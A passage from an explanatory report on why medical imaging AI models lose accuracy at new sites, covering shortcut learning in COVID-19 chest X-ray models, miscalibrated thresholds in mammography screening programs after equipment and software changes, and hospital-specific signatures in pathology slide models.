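| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | COVID-19 from Hannover, pneumonia from the NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Both from Valencia, Spain, but the pneumonia images from before the pandemic | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Zhang and colleagues | COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Both classes from the same Detroit hospitals in the same months | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

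The two studies set different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable, and the first internal AUC was measured on only 30 images. But within each study, the model with the worse internal result did better on external data. The Valencia images came from one regional health system and were processed by one team, yet the model lost most of its apparent skill on images from new sources. This was probably because the two classes in its training data came from different years. The Detroit data also lacked that difference, and the model's internal AUC predicted its external AUCs well.

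The score of 0.38 is worse than guessing, as in the test with children's X-rays. A model that sorts images by collection can score above or below 0.5 on a new collection, depending on which of its training collections the new one resembles.

Cropping did not solve the problem here either. Ben Ahmed and colleagues had already cropped their images to the area around the lungs, which removed most of the letters and arrows. Zhang and colleagues suspected contrast and sharpness, which vary with the machine and its software and affect the lungs as much as the edges. To test this, they took normal X-rays, altered the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to tell the two halves apart. Although these networks were not trained on any COVID-19 images, they separated positive from negative images in COVIDx with an AUC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. On three datasets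 curated by medical professionals, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

Models trained on COVIDx also failed for reasons other than shortcuts. Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, retrained three published models on COVIDx to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. Accuracy was 86% to 88% on COVIDx but at most 45% on an external set and on patients from Leeds. Random guessing among the three classes would give about 33%. The team traced 4,305 of the COVIDx "pneumonia" images to their original labels and found that only 264 had been labelled pneumonia. The rest showed other conditions, such as fluid around the lung. The "normal" class left out patients with other lung diseases, who are common in real hospitals. So at Leeds the labels meant something different and the task was harder, which would have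 reduced accuracy even without a shortcut.

### What explanation methods can establish

The black-square test and Zhang's contrast test show that a dataset makes a shortcut available, but not that a particular model uses it. The best evidence that a model uses a shortcut comes from changing only the suspected feature and checking whether the score moves, as the Washington team did with the text. Generative changes can reveal features that nobody had suspected, but they may alter several things at once, which makes it harder to tell which one mattered.

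Saliency maps are useful mainly for suggesting what to test. If they repeatedly highlight a letter in the corner of the image, something is probably wrong, because no sign of COVID-19 appears there. A map centred on the lungs is much weaker evidence that the model is working properly, since a model that responds to the contrast of the lung area could produce the same map as one that detects pneumonia. When Ben Ahmed and colleagues adapted their model to new sources with 80 images per class, its accuracy on those sources improved, but the saliency maps could not show whether it still relied on shortcuts. Janizek also warned that a model can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays.

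Developers also offer saliency maps to doctors as a safeguard, expecting them to notice when a model has used the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps contain the information doctors would need to do this. They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and examined the networks' positive findings at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of these findings were wrong, depending on the network and the site. For each finding, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest.

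If plausible maps went with correct findings, this measure would rank correct findings above wrong ones. For the convolutional network, the type most earlier studies used, the measure's AUC for this ranking was 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The distance between the model's score and its threshold, which requires no map, did better at the NIH (0.65) and in Hanoi (0.69). Adding the maps to a detector based on the model's confidence never raised the AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse. The study assessed the maps automatically, and doctors reading them might learn more. But the results give little reason to rely on heatmaps to catch individual errors at a new hospital.

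### The review by Roberts and colleagues

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed the articles and preprints available by October 2020 that described new models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. Their search found 2,212 papers, of which 415 looked relevant from their titles and abstracts and 319 still did after a full reading. They then discarded papers that did not document their methods well enough to be reproduced, which left 61 in the preprint; the journal version followed in 2021. They concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

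Forty-seven of the 61 papers reported only internal tests. Thirteen reported external tests, but one of these unintentionally used images from the model's own training data. This mistake was easy to make with what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets", which people assembled from other datasets and released under new names, sometimes with duplicate images. Sixteen papers used the same collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as their comparison group, often without mentioning the ages. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, so nobody could be sure that the patients in them had COVID-19. On a standard checklist, 54 papers had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and for the other seven the risk was unclear.

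Roberts and colleagues judged the evidence in the papers, and their verdict does not prove that every model was bad. They say their documentation check excluded several high-quality articles from leading journals. But Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021) support their criticism of the data in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*. They found that only nine of more than a hundred public datasets had enough documentation to assess their risk of bias, and that most of the datasets used in 201 peer-reviewed papers were not among the nine.

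Researchers still combine sources in this way. *Codebook-guided multi-cue normality modeling for pulmonary CT anomaly detection*, from September 2026, draws on several public CT collections and acknowledges that it cannot exclude source bias. But it also compares healthy and sick patients from the same dataset, a check that most of the 2020 papers lacked.

### Were any of these models used on patients?

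Apparently very few COVID-19 X-ray models were used in patient care. DeGrave told the Allen School that complete information was unavailable but that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent". Doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, and hospitals worried about liability had little reason to rely on untested software. Several hospitals did install at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. The pandemic did disrupt some models that hospitals already depended on, such as sepsis alarms. The X-ray models failed mostly as published research, and the main known harm was wasted effort at a time when working tools would have been valuable.

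*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes a more carefully built model that did run live. The team trained it mainly on X-rays from their own Minnesota hospital system and restricted it to the lungs to discourage shortcuts. Its AUC was above 0.95 on public datasets, which they called unrealistic, but 0.80 on later patients from the same system, 0.76 at Indiana University and 0.72 at Emory University in Georgia. In November 2020, they connected it to the patient records of 12 hospitals for research purposes. Its live AUC was 0.70, with no significant decline over 19 weeks. The live test left out patients already known to have COVID-19, which may have made it harder than the earlier tests.

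Better training data helped, but models still did poorly on some groups of patients. For *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), Harkness, Frangi and colleagues retrained ten published model designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations from 25 British hospital centres. The models performed about as well as radiologists on British patients, but poorly on patients from Granada in Spain. They also routinely failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases, who are also among the hardest for doctors to diagnose.

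A model with an easier task, finding pneumonia of any cause in people who might have COVID-19, performed better in practice. Doctors at Singapore's national COVID-19 screening facility used it in their daily work to move abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* reports an AUC of 0.95 in live use. The developers first trained the model on NIH images, then on more than 4,000 X-rays from their own institution.

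## Breast screening: new machines, software updates and wrong thresholds

Many of the chest X-ray models ranked patients badly at hospitals that had not supplied their training images. Most of the problems with commercial programs that read mammograms (breast X-rays) have instead come from the preset threshold, which flags far too many women or too few at a new site, even though the program still ranks them well.

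In Britain, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers examine each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The recall rate is the share of screened women who are recalled. About one in five recalled women turns out to have breast cancer, according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026). An interval cancer is one found between screening rounds, after a screening that did not detect it.

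### A threshold that flagged half the women in Grampian

Mia, a program from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, gives each woman's four mammograms a single score between 0 and 1. The company had set the threshold for recall at 0.1117. Researchers from the University of Aberdeen and NHS Grampian, in north-east Scotland, tested Mia on stored mammograms from 55,916 screenings between April 2016 and March 2019. Human readers had found 450 cancers in these screenings.

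Mia's AUC was 0.95. At the preset threshold it caught 97.3% of the cancers, but it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. Only 1.6% of the women Mia flagged, or about one in 60, had a cancer that screening had found.

The company had trained and tested Mia on machines from four manufacturers, including Hologic, which made all five of Grampian's. But it had never evaluated the program on Grampian's model, the Selenia Dimensions, and had calibrated it on an older Hologic model. In the University of Aberdeen's *Grampian team pioneers breast screening Artificial Intelligence*, the radiologist Gerald Lip describes Mia as "too sensitive" when first applied to the local images, and the physicist Roger Staff says the technology is "not quite 'plug and play'".

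### A step in the monthly figures

The researchers gave the company 16,204 of the screenings, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, so that it could work out a threshold for Grampian, and the company arrived at 0.2938. When the researchers plotted Mia's monthly recall rate at this threshold, they saw it jump on four of the five machines, on a different date for each.

Every digital mammogram has a header, a block of data that records how the machine took and processed the image. Mia had not changed, but the headers showed that each jump coincided with an update to that machine's software.

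| | Before the update (version 1.7) | After the update (version 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The different dates are good evidence that the update was the cause. A change in which women attended, or in how often they had cancer, would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time, and the human readers would probably have recalled more women too. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, did not get the update during the study.

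Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) report in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that the update changed the sharpness of the images in a way barely visible to the human eye. They identify the update as version 1.10.0.412, which conflicts with the version numbers that the Grampian researchers reported. In the terms used earlier, this change was an acquisition shift.

However, the update doesn't explain most of the original 47.7%, because only 10,256 of the 55,916 screenings came after it. Even if Mia had flagged all of those, it would still have had to flag at least 36% of the earlier ones to reach 47.7%. So the preset threshold was already badly wrong for Grampian's machines before the update made the problem worse.

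### What recalibration achieved and what it cost

No single local threshold could suit both versions of the software, so the company set one of 0.2712 for images taken before the update and another of 0.4319 for images taken after it. Few of the cancers in its data dated from after the update, so the researchers supplied 35 more to make the second threshold less dependent on chance. They then tested both thresholds on the 45,444 screenings that the company had not used for calibration.

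| | Women flagged | Cancers flagged, of 303 | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 (98.3%) | 52.1% | 1.4% |
| Mia, a threshold for each software version | 13.0% | 277 (91.4%) | 87.6% | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 (86.1%) | 95.2% | 10.7% |

Recalibration reduced the number of women flagged by 16,033 and the number of cancers flagged by 21, or about 760 fewer women flagged for each cancer no longer flagged. Most screening programmes would probably accept that trade-off, especially with human readers still examining the same images. But Mia still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader did, and more than the 9% that British standards allow for a service with two readers and arbitration. The researchers concluded that Mia would work best combined with human readers.

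Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which both human readers had missed or dismissed. Some of these would have been luck, since a program that flags 13% of women at random would include about 18 of them. A flag also does not guarantee an earlier diagnosis, because a doctor following it up might find nothing. On review, the clinical team could see no lesion on the earlier mammograms of 15 of the 47 women.

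Recalibrating the threshold required many local cancer cases. At Grampian's rate of eight cancers per 1,000 screenings, a service has to screen about 25,000 women to collect 200 cases, which would take Grampian around 16 months. After a software update, the service has to collect new cases unless it can use images from another site with the same machine and software version. The researchers suggested national datasets because many centres would lack the data or expertise to set a threshold themselves.

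### GEMINI: what was live and what was simulated

The same service then used a newer version of Mia on current patients, in a project called GEMINI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women screened between February and October 2023. Two people read every mammogram as usual, without seeing Mia's output.

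In the live part, two or three senior readers did an extra check of the images when Mia had flagged a woman for recall but the human readers had decided against it. The areas Mia had marked as suspicious were outlined for them. They checked images from 1,345 women and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra check increased the number detected by 10.4%, or one more cancer per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate by 11.3% and the reading workload by 6% in relative terms.

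Most of the extra reviews (63%) took 30 seconds or less. In over half the cases they dismissed, the senior readers had compared the images with the woman's earlier mammograms, which Mia cannot do, and seen no notable change.

De Vries and colleagues estimated the savings in work after the study by simulating what would have happened if Mia had replaced the second reader whenever Mia and the first reader both saw no reason to recall. Combined with the live check, this arrangement would have kept the gain of 11 cancers, left the recall rate almost unchanged (0.8% lower) and cut the number of human readings by 31%. The 31% figure assumes that one senior reader handles each extra review. With two readers it would be 25%, and with three 19%. The simulation also assumes that first readers would work in the same way if they knew that no second person would check most of their decisions.

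The gain is based on 11 cancers, so its true size is uncertain. It also applies only to women whose images Mia could process, and about a tenth of examinations fell outside Mia's permitted uses. A coding error in the hospital's computer system kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching Mia, though their cancer and recall rates were similar to the other women's.

GEMINI is an encouraging but lenient test of recalibration. Its thresholds came from the earlier Grampian images. The company recommended recalibrating again before the start, but there was no time and the data rules made it difficult. At the threshold used for the live check, Mia flagged 14.6% of women, close to the 13.0% in the earlier study. However, the service had paused all changes to its mammography machines during the project because of what had happened before. GEMINI therefore shows that a locally tuned threshold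 can hold for seven months on stable equipment, but it doesn't show how well a service would cope with another update.

### Google's system in London

A different program had the same problem in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's mammography system on stored images from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The system flagged 6.5% of the women, while the first human reader flagged 5.5%, and it caught more of the cancers that appeared over the following 39 months.

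The team then connected the system to two London services with 12 screening sites, from November 2023 to February 2024. It scored the mammograms of 9,266 women within minutes of the examination but did not affect their care. The team had chosen a separate threshold for each service using that service's older images. After about two weeks, they compared the system's recall rate with the first reader's.

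| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System's recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader in the same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| System's recall rate, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader in the same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The system ranked cases as well as before, with a per-breast AUC of 0.98 on both the old and new images, although the new images included only 73 cancers. Someone monitoring only the AUC would not have noticed that the system flagged two to three times as many women as a human reader.

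Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to several changes over the eight years between the two sets of images, including the arrival of newer machines. In the older data, the system had flagged 6.3% of women X-rayed on the Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those X-rayed on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions, the machine that had caused the trouble in Grampian. Human readers had also begun to recall fewer healthy women.

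### Adjusting a threshold without knowing who has cancer

After two weeks, the London team did not yet know which women had cancer, so they could not recalibrate as Grampian had. They used the recall rate instead. They aimed for a threshold at which the system would recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader and the predicted number of arbitration cases would stay below 2.5 times the usual number.

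This method is fast and needs no diagnoses, but it only partly worked. Service 1 ended up exactly two points above its first reader, while service 2 was still more than five points above. A higher recall rate may mean that the scores have drifted, but it may also mean that more of the women attending have cancer. In that case, raising the threshold would be a mistake. Cancer was more common among the women screened after the adjustment than among those screened before it.

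Small weekly numbers make drift hard to see. Service 1 contributed 3,220 women and 23 cancers over the whole study, or roughly 300 to 400 women and two or three cancers a week. If the true recall rate is 5% and 400 women attend, the weekly figure will often vary between 3% and 7% by chance. A rise from 5% to 6% would be hard to distinguish from that variation, though a threefold rise would be clear.

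A fall in sensitivity is much harder to detect. With only three cancers a week, missing one more than usual is weak evidence of a fall. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes roughly 150 to 200 cancers. A service of this size would need about a year or more to find that many, and its machines may well have had another update by then.

### Three machines in Switzerland

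In Grampian and London the scores were too high for the threshold. Scores that are too low are more dangerous, because they cause missed cancers instead of unnecessary tests, and both errors can occur in one screening programme. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested ProFound AI, a commercial program from the American company iCAD, on 22,673 mammograms from the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. Six screening sites took them in 2022 and 2023 on three types of machine.

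The program gives a score from 0 to 100. Blum and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all the images together and then for each type of machine.

| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips L50 | GE Pristina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Median score | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| **One threshold for all** | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Women flagged | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
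| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| **A threshold for each machine** | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Women flagged | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% |

With the single threshold, a woman's chance of being flagged depended heavily on which machine her local site owned. The women screened on different machines were similar, and the gap in scores remained after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery. Separate thresholds cut the overall share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% while catching slightly more cancers.

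On the Philips images, the program still missed 8 of the 33 cancers that the radiologists had found at screening. Blum and colleagues suspect it had learned from too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that most of the roughly six million training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has published no details. The researchers advise screening programmes to consider not using such software on a machine where it performs poorly.

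The shortfall in sensitivity on Philips images may come partly from chance and partly from the rule for choosing thresholds. The sensitivity estimate rests on only 35 cancers, with a 95% interval from 60% to 90%. The Philips threshold was also the strictest in practice, as it flagged the smallest share of women and had the highest specificity. A lower threshold would have caught at least as many cancers but raised more false alarms. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips images, not far below the 86.8% on GE and 87.7% on Siemens, and the study is too small to tell how much worse the model's ranking was on Philips images. Blum and colleagues also chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, which makes all the recalibrated results look somewhat better than they would on new images.

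Separate thresholds make the scores harder to interpret for radiologists who see them. A score of 20 is above the threshold for a Philips image but far below the threshold for a Siemens one, and the same radiologist may read both in one morning. The software's licence covered all three machines, and neither the screening programme nor its radiologists had known that the scores differed.

### How often the equipment and the programs change

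Updates like the one in Grampian are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected image headers dated between January 2023 and February 2024 from 498 mammography machines across the United Kingdom. They found seven models, each with between two and seven software versions in use. The 126 Selenia Dimensions machines ran seven versions. Sites also chose different styles of image processing, and some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose while others used 150%. Some updates cannot be undone if they cause problems.

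The audit did not measure how these differences affect any program's scores, and many may have no effect. Setting a separate threshold for every combination of model, version and setting would be impractical, because few combinations would have enough cancers to calibrate on. Mackenzie and colleagues argue that companies should train their programs on the unprocessed images, which vary less between versions. Hospitals rarely store those images and would have to start doing so.

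The reading program gets updates too. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a widely studied commercial program, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screenings, all taken on one model of machine. The newer version was better at detecting cancers found at screening, with an AUC of 0.976, against 0.949 for the older version. It gave 93.5% of these cancers the top score of 10, while the older version gave that score to 87.1%.

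Even so, the same score no longer meant quite the same thing. The share of women with a score of 2 rose from 5.0% to 9.1%. Among women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, the share with the top score rose from 25.2% to 31.4%. The number of interval cancers with the top score barely changed, from 90 to 89 of 200, but 23 had entered the top group and 24 had left it. A service that sends only top-scoring women for a second reading would therefore need to check its threshold after an improvement as well as after a fault.

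### Evidence that screening programs can work well

These failures don't show that mammography programs fail in general. The best evidence on that question comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial described in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

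| | With AI support | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The trial also met its aim of showing that AI support did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, although the difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that radiologists had 44.2% fewer readings to do.

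The trial's design limits the harm a wrong threshold can do, because at least one radiologist read every examination. Scores that were too high would mainly have added second readings, but low scores would have been more serious, because some women with cancer would have had their examinations read by one radiologist instead of two. Blum and colleagues list the trial among studies that tested a program on a single type of mammography machine, so it provides little evidence about moving a program to different equipment.

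Results from routine use elsewhere are also good, though these studies did not use random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review from December 2025, reports on a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, at almost the same recall rate. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while recalls fell by about a fifth.

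Britain has been more cautious. In March 2026, the University of Glasgow noted that the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend AI for the NHS breast screening programme and had earlier found the evidence insufficient. A much larger British study, EDITH, is meant to test AI at sites across the country, which use many combinations of machine and software. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a planned size of 660,000 women.

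## Tumours on tissue slides: stains, scanners and hospital signatures

Pathologists diagnose nearly all cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and hospitals increasingly scan the slides so that people and programs can read them on a computer. A mammogram passes through only one machine and its software before a program scores it, but a tissue slide goes through several more steps, each of which can affect the image differently in different laboratories.

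### From tissue to image

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, describe how preparing and scanning a slide produces the marks. Technicians preserve the tissue by freezing it or by fixing it in formalin and embedding it in paraffin wax, and each method changes how the tissue looks. They then cut it into thin sections and stain these with two dyes, hematoxylin (blue-purple) and eosin (pink). The colours depend on the stain recipe and on how long the tissue stays in each dye. The digital image also depends on the scanner's resolution and calibration.

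*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) also lists section thickness and dye batch among the differences between laboratories. Scanners differ too, in colour response, compression and image processing. These are all acquisition shifts. But hospitals also treat different patients, so some of the differences between their slides reflect real differences in disease.

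A scanned slide can take up several gigabytes, so most models process it in small squares called patches.

### Camelyon17: five hospitals and fifty slides

A widely used test of this problem comes from Camelyon17, a competition to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under real distribution shifts, includes a version made from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The WILDS team cut the slides into about 456,000 patches of 96 by 96 pixels. For each patch, the model must decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. They do in half the patches, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

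The team trained a DenseNet-121, the same type of network as in the pneumonia study, on patches from three hospitals. They used the fourth to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. They kept the fifth for the final test because its patches looked the most distinctive. They trained the network ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images.

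| Source of the test patches | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

With that much variation, two runs with identical settings could easily differ by seven points or more at the fifth hospital. Some runs did well there, but results at the other four hospitals did not reliably predict which ones. WILDS therefore requires researchers to report ten runs on this dataset, instead of the usual three.

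The fall from 93.2% to 70.3% probably overstates the effect of changing hospitals. The internal test patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap, so that test was easier than one on new patients at the same hospitals. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the team moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Much of the loss therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides, not from tissue that was harder to classify.

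Three training methods meant to make models robust scored lower at the fifth hospital than ordinary training, which scored 70.3%. CORAL, which penalises differences between hospitals in the average and spread of the network's internal features, scored 59.5%. IRM, which favours features for which the same final classifier works best at every hospital, scored 64.2%. Group DRO, which concentrates on whichever training hospital the model performs worst at, scored 68.4%.

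The gap is still there in newer work. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the ordinary training and got 96.6% on the training hospitals, 78.7% on the fourth hospital and 67.3% on the fifth.

These figures don't show how a typical pathology model performs at a new hospital, because the WILDS team selected datasets with large drops in performance, and one of its two leaderboards for Camelyon17 forbids techniques designed for stain colours. *WILDS* reports that methods that vary the stain colours during training can close the gap on a similar dataset made from the same slides.

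### The Cancer Genome Atlas and its contributing hospitals

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public archive with more than 20,000 slide images of 24 tumour types, along with clinical and genetic data. Many hospitals and tissue banks contributed to it. Researchers have used it to train models that predict survival or genetic mutations from a slide, often without testing them on slides from any other source.

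Howard and colleagues examined six cancers in the archive, with over 3,000 patients. They trained a network to identify which site had submitted a slide, and its average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 depending on the cancer. Differences between the patients explain little of this, since a network given only clinical facts, such as age and tumour stage, averaged an AUC of 0.623.

*Biased data, biased AI* found the same signal across more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on everyday photographs identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and features from a network trained to recognise cancer types on TCGA slides exceeded 86%. So the second network, though trained only to classify cancers, had also learned something about where the slides came from.

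For breast cancer, Howard and colleagues found that patients' age, ancestry, hormone receptor status and disease progression all varied significantly between sites. Most patients' cancer progressed within three years at only two sites. The University of Chicago was the only site where most patients had African ancestry, so a model that recognises Chicago's staining can predict a patient's ancestry without learning anything about the tumour.

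### What colour normalisation leaves behind

The usual remedy is stain normalisation, which recolours every image to match a common standard. Howard and colleagues tried several versions, including conversion to greyscale. With each version, the AUC for identifying which hospital a slide came from stayed above 0.85 for every cancer they studied.

Normalisation evened out some simple colour measures, such as the average amount of red, but had little effect on texture (how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related). The researchers also added an artificial staining defect to some slides from a single hospital. A network identified the altered slides perfectly before normalisation and with an AUC of at least 0.934 after it.

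### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

Developers often test a model by threefold cross-validation. They divide the patients into three groups, train on two and test on the third, and repeat until each group has been the test set. If patients from one hospital are in all three groups, a model can score well by recognising the hospital. Howard and colleagues propose putting all of a hospital's patients in the same group, so that the model is never tested on a hospital it was trained on.

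A random allocation of whole sites could leave one group with most of the cases, so they choose the allocation by quadratic programming, a method for minimising a sum of squares under constraints. Let *n*(s,c) be the number of patients in class *c* at site *s*, and *N*(c) the total in that class. Let *x*(s,g) be 1 if site *s* goes into group *g* and 0 otherwise. The problem can be written as

minimise Σ over *g* and *c* of [Σ over *s* of *n*(s,c) × *x*(s,g) − *N*(c)/3]²

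with each site in exactly one group. The sum is zero when every group has exactly a third of each class. In 32 of 58 prediction tasks, the method balanced the classes as well as an ordinary split did. The serious imbalances were all in colorectal cancer, where fewer sites had contributed.

The two kinds of split gave very different results for some tasks.

| Prediction from the slide | Cancer | AUC, sites mixed | AUC, sites kept apart |
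|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry | Lung, squamous cell | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Progression within three years | Lung, squamous cell | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Progression within three years | Head and neck | 0.614 | 0.548 |
| Mutation in the gene RHOA | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |

Models could predict 56 of the 58 features better than chance when the sites were mixed, but 20 of those 56 were no longer detectable when the sites were kept apart. Features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade and the main types of breast cancer, could still be predicted well, as could several mutations.

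Some of the failures may be due to chance, because a few of the mutations were rare. The stricter split can also hide a real biological link that occurs at only one site. It changes only the estimate of accuracy, so a model later trained on all the sites can still use their signatures.

Howard and colleagues still recommend normalisation. With Macenko normalisation, the best version, 17.5% of the predictable features became undetectable when the sites were kept apart, compared with 35.7% without it. Normalisation seems to make models depend less on the signature, even though a network can still find it.

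### Pretrained models: grouping by hospital or by biology

Most new pathology models start from a foundation model, a large network trained without labels on patches from thousands or millions of slides. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and patches it treats as similar have similar embeddings. A developer then trains a small classifier on the embeddings for a particular task.

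Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that this kind of training is designed to capture any difference between images, including technical ones. Large and varied training data may therefore not remove the effect of laboratory differences on these models.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, devised a measure of which differences dominate. For every patch, they looked at the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated

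robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same medical centre

They tested ten models on 2,000 patches covering five cancers and five centres. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2's index was 0.74, and a simple classifier identified the centre from the model's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

The grouping also caused errors. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the cancer type of its nearest neighbours, then checked which neighbours had led to wrong answers. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of those neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch, but for Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of them came from that centre.

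Kömen and colleagues extended the work to 20 models and 34 centres in the PathoROB benchmark. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the benchmark's revised index, where 1 means full robustness. Models with more training data tended to score higher. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the study, describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

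Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran a test much like that of Zech and colleagues, who varied the split of pneumonia cases between two hospitals. They used six pretrained models and four cancer tasks, each with slides from two centres. They varied the association between centre and diagnosis in the training slides from none to the maximum, and used test slides with no such association.

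Accuracy generally fell as the association grew. With one common way of combining patches, accuracy averaged over the whole range was 85.0% for CONCH and 76.5% for KEEP, both trained on images and text, and 67% to 72% for the four models trained on images alone. These averages reflect both a model's basic skill at the task and its resistance to the shortcut, so a low average does not prove that a model relied heavily on the centre.

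### The same slides on five scanners

Comparisons between hospitals cannot separate the effect of the scanner from the effects of the staining and the patients. Thiringer and colleagues isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital on five scanners. They tested 13 pathology models and a network trained on everyday photographs. For each, they trained classifiers on TCGA slides to predict tumour grade and three routine markers used in choosing treatment.

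The AUC was mostly similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, so each scanner might need its own threshold, as in breast screening. None of the models was reliably robust, and their size and age were poor guides to which did better.

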